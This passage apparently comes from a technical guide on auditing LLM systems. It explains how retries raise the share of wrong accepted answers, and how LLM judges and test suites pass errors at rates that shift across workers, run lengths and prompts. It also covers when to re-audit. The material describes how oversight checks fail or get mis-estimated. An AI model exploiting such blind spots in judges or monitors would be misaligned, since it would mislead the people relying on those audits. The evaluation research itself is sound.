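Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when they allowed a model more attempts at a coding task, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong. They generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding problems. They used the benchmark's own tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which of the passing programs were correct. As in the example above, most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model.

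They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. In the worked example, the best limit at that penalty is one attempt. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The models are old and the tasks simple, so the exact limits won't carry over to current systems, but the problem can arise wherever tasks differ in difficulty and the checker sometimes passes wrong answers.

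*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar increase in mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered each problem up to eight times, and a program compared its final answers with reference answers. Mathematicians then reviewed 100 passing answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| When the first pass came | Wrong according to mathematicians | Wrong according to a 32-billion-parameter LLM judge | Wrong according to a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge |
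|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts 1–2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| Attempts 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| Attempts 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be. The program compared only final answers, so many of the answers that the mathematicians rejected probably reached the expected result through bad reasoning. The first group also leaves out problems on which both of the first two answers passed, so 28% is probably higher than the rate for all first and second attempts. Both LLM judges found the increase but reported far fewer errors than the mathematicians did, so a designer who used either judge to check the effect of retries would badly underestimate the number of wrong answers.

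Some systems replace a failed answer with a new one without checking the replacement. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only about 12% of the wrong answers flagged by a detector became right on a retry, and some correct answers it had flagged became wrong. Retrying would help only if at least 85.9% of the flagged answers were wrong, and 87.6% were. The margin is so small that a better worker could turn the gain into a loss, as with the revising steps in the previous section.

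### Changing the worker, the checker or the prompt

LLM checkers pass a larger share of strong workers' errors than of weak workers' errors, as described in the section on checkers. Iyengar found the same for fixed test suites. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model's passing programs can still be more likely to be correct, because it writes fewer wrong programs.

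If the checker gives a score, the designer can partly offset the higher false-pass rate by adjusting the pass mark. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 scoring models. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often. When the pass mark for each Llama model was set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often. Setting the new pass mark requires labeled answers from the new worker. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that only reports pass or fail.

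Asking the checker more often can raise or lower its false-pass rate. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen LLM judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On graduate-level science questions, the majority passed about a quarter fewer wrong answers. On competition mathematics, it passed slightly more (53.4% instead of 50.7%), because many wrong answers fooled most of the judges. Even where the extra verdicts helped, the gain forecast from average error rates was about twice the true gain.

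Smaller changes can also alter error rates. In an experiment by Reitich, one model wrote four answers to each of 200 school math problems and a second model chose among them. When the first answer stayed at the top of the list, the second model replaced about 2% of the correct first answers with wrong ones. When Reitich shuffled the list, it replaced about 8%. It also replaced more of the wrong first answers with correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed either change.

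The way a task is described could also affect how well a model does it. Suppose a worker gets 1% of claims wrong when the prompt presents them as routine checks, and 3% when the prompt presents the same claims as part of a safety review. An audit that covered only routine checks would then understate the error rate on safety reviews by a factor of three.

Longer tasks can also bring new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access and used the failures to build new tests.

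### Why a judge's error rates don't carry over between agents

An LLM judge's error rates can change even if the judge itself stays the same. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct short runs and 12% of correct long ones. If 30% of an agent's correct runs are long, the judge's false-alarm rate for that agent is 5%. If 80% of another agent's correct runs are long, the rate for that agent is 10%. The rates differ even if the judge's input doesn't identify the agent.

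Ameur and colleagues work out how much this distorts Rogan and Gladen's correction, which subtracts a judge's expected mistakes from its flag rate. They state the result for success rates. For wrong outputs, let s and f be the detection and false-alarm rates that auditors measured on earlier outputs, and let sₐ and fₐ be the judge's true rates for agent a, whose true wrong-output rate is δ. With plenty of data, the corrected estimate is too high by

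[δ(sₐ − s) + (1 − δ)(fₐ − f)] / (s − f)

The first term is the change in the detection rate, weighted by the share of wrong outputs. The second is the change in the false-alarm rate, weighted by the share of correct outputs.

The second term matters most for a good agent. Suppose the judge from earlier sections, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, checks an agent that gets 2% of its outputs wrong. If the judge detects only 60% of this agent's errors, the estimated error rate falls to about 1.5%. If instead the judge's false-alarm rate for this agent is 10%, the estimate rises to about 8.5%. The agent would then look worse than one with a true error rate of 5% for which the judge's old rates still hold. In general, the ranking of two agents reverses when the difference between their biases favors the worse agent and is larger than the true difference between their error rates.

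Ameur and colleagues tested a reused correction on a benchmark of four agents. They gave it the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration data, so any bias came from applying those rates to other agents. In the worst case, the estimated success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and none of 250 repetitions ranked all four agents correctly. The largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points when the researchers used the augmented estimator to combine the judge's verdicts with human labels for a random sample of each agent's runs. Because the benchmark is semi-synthetic, the results support the formula and the remedy but don't show how large the bias is for real agents. Ameur and colleagues say that tests with real agents and live judges are still needed.

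Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each type of run would also remove the bias, but it takes many labels. Another simulation divided runs into 48 types by length, subject and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's runs belonged to types with enough labels to estimate the judge's error rates. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 percentage points. Labeling a random 12% of the new agent's runs reduced the average error to about 2 points.

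### A warning from web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 LLM judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs in which four LLM agents tried to complete tasks on websites. One GPT-4o judge was wrong about 5% of the runs it passed on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, and 37% of those it passed on the harder WorkArena++. Part of that gap would appear even if the judge's error rates were the same on both sets, because agents fail more often on harder tasks, which gives the judge more failed runs to pass by mistake.

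Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of the same data that avoids this problem by including only successful runs. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third, which included runs that reached the step limit. An agent that usually takes more steps would therefore look much worse than it is. Correcting each agent's success rate with judge error rates measured on the other agents gave results that ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high.

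Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and they warn that length may not be the cause of the drop. Long runs may involve harder tasks or more confusing pages, for example. They plan to test this by presenting the same runs to the judges in different ways, but haven't done so yet. For an audit, the cause matters less than the size of the drop, since any change that gives the judge longer runs is a reason to check its error rates again.

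### When to audit again

The table lists changes that should prompt a new audit and the old labels that remain useful after each one.

| What changed | What to measure again | Old labels that remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's model, prompt, tools or input | The worker's error rate, and the checker's and judge's error rates on its outputs | None for the worker's new rate; saved errors give a rough first test of the checker |
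| Checker's model, prompt or tests | Its false-pass and false-fail rates | All labels on the same worker's outputs, unless someone used them to tune the checker |
| Number of retries, or the voting rule | The share of wrong outputs among those accepted | Labels on individual attempts or votes, if these work as before |
| Task mix | Error rates on new types of task | Labels on existing types, with new weights |
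| Judge | Its detection and false-alarm rates | All human labels on the same agent's outputs |
| Standard of correctness | Every rate that depends on it | Labels that the new wording can't affect |

When a system starts to retry, auditors should sample later attempts separately. In the worked example with ten attempts, 7% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, but 65% of those accepted later are. If the worker also receives the reason its earlier attempt failed, its input has changed, so error rates estimated from labels on independent attempts no longer apply.

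### A small continuing audit

Some changes happen without the team choosing them, such as when users bring harder tasks or a supplier updates a model. A small random audit every week can reveal large changes of this kind.

Suppose a worker's error rate is 0.5%, auditors label 100 random surviving outputs a week, and three or more errors trigger a full audit. At five minutes per label, the labeling takes about eight hours a week. While the rate stays at 0.5%, a false alarm occurs about once every 70 weeks. If the rate jumps to 3%, the chance of an alarm is 58% in the first week and 82% within two weeks. If it only doubles to 1%, the alarm takes about three months on average. A designer with a tight error budget therefore needs more labels per week or a method that combines results across weeks, such as a confidence sequence, restarted after every known change.

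Because the weekly sample is random, it includes outputs that the judge passed, so it can also show when the judge starts to miss more errors.

### Which old labels to keep

Replacing the model doesn't change whether an old output was correct under the standard used to label it, but the old outputs no longer represent what the system produces. Suppose auditors have labeled 250 outputs from the old worker and 50 from the new one, and found no errors. Pooling the labels would give an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, but the 50 new labels alone give 5.8%. If the two versions are similar, the designer can use the old labels as a prior, but should count them as fewer than 250.

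When the standard changes, auditors can relabel old outputs if the worker's instructions stayed the same, and draw a new sample if the instructions changed too. Liu and colleagues made a similar distinction when they found defects in the graders for their software-rebuilding tasks. They rescored the saved work if the task's specification stayed the same, but reran the agents if it gained information, because an agent with better instructions might have produced something different.
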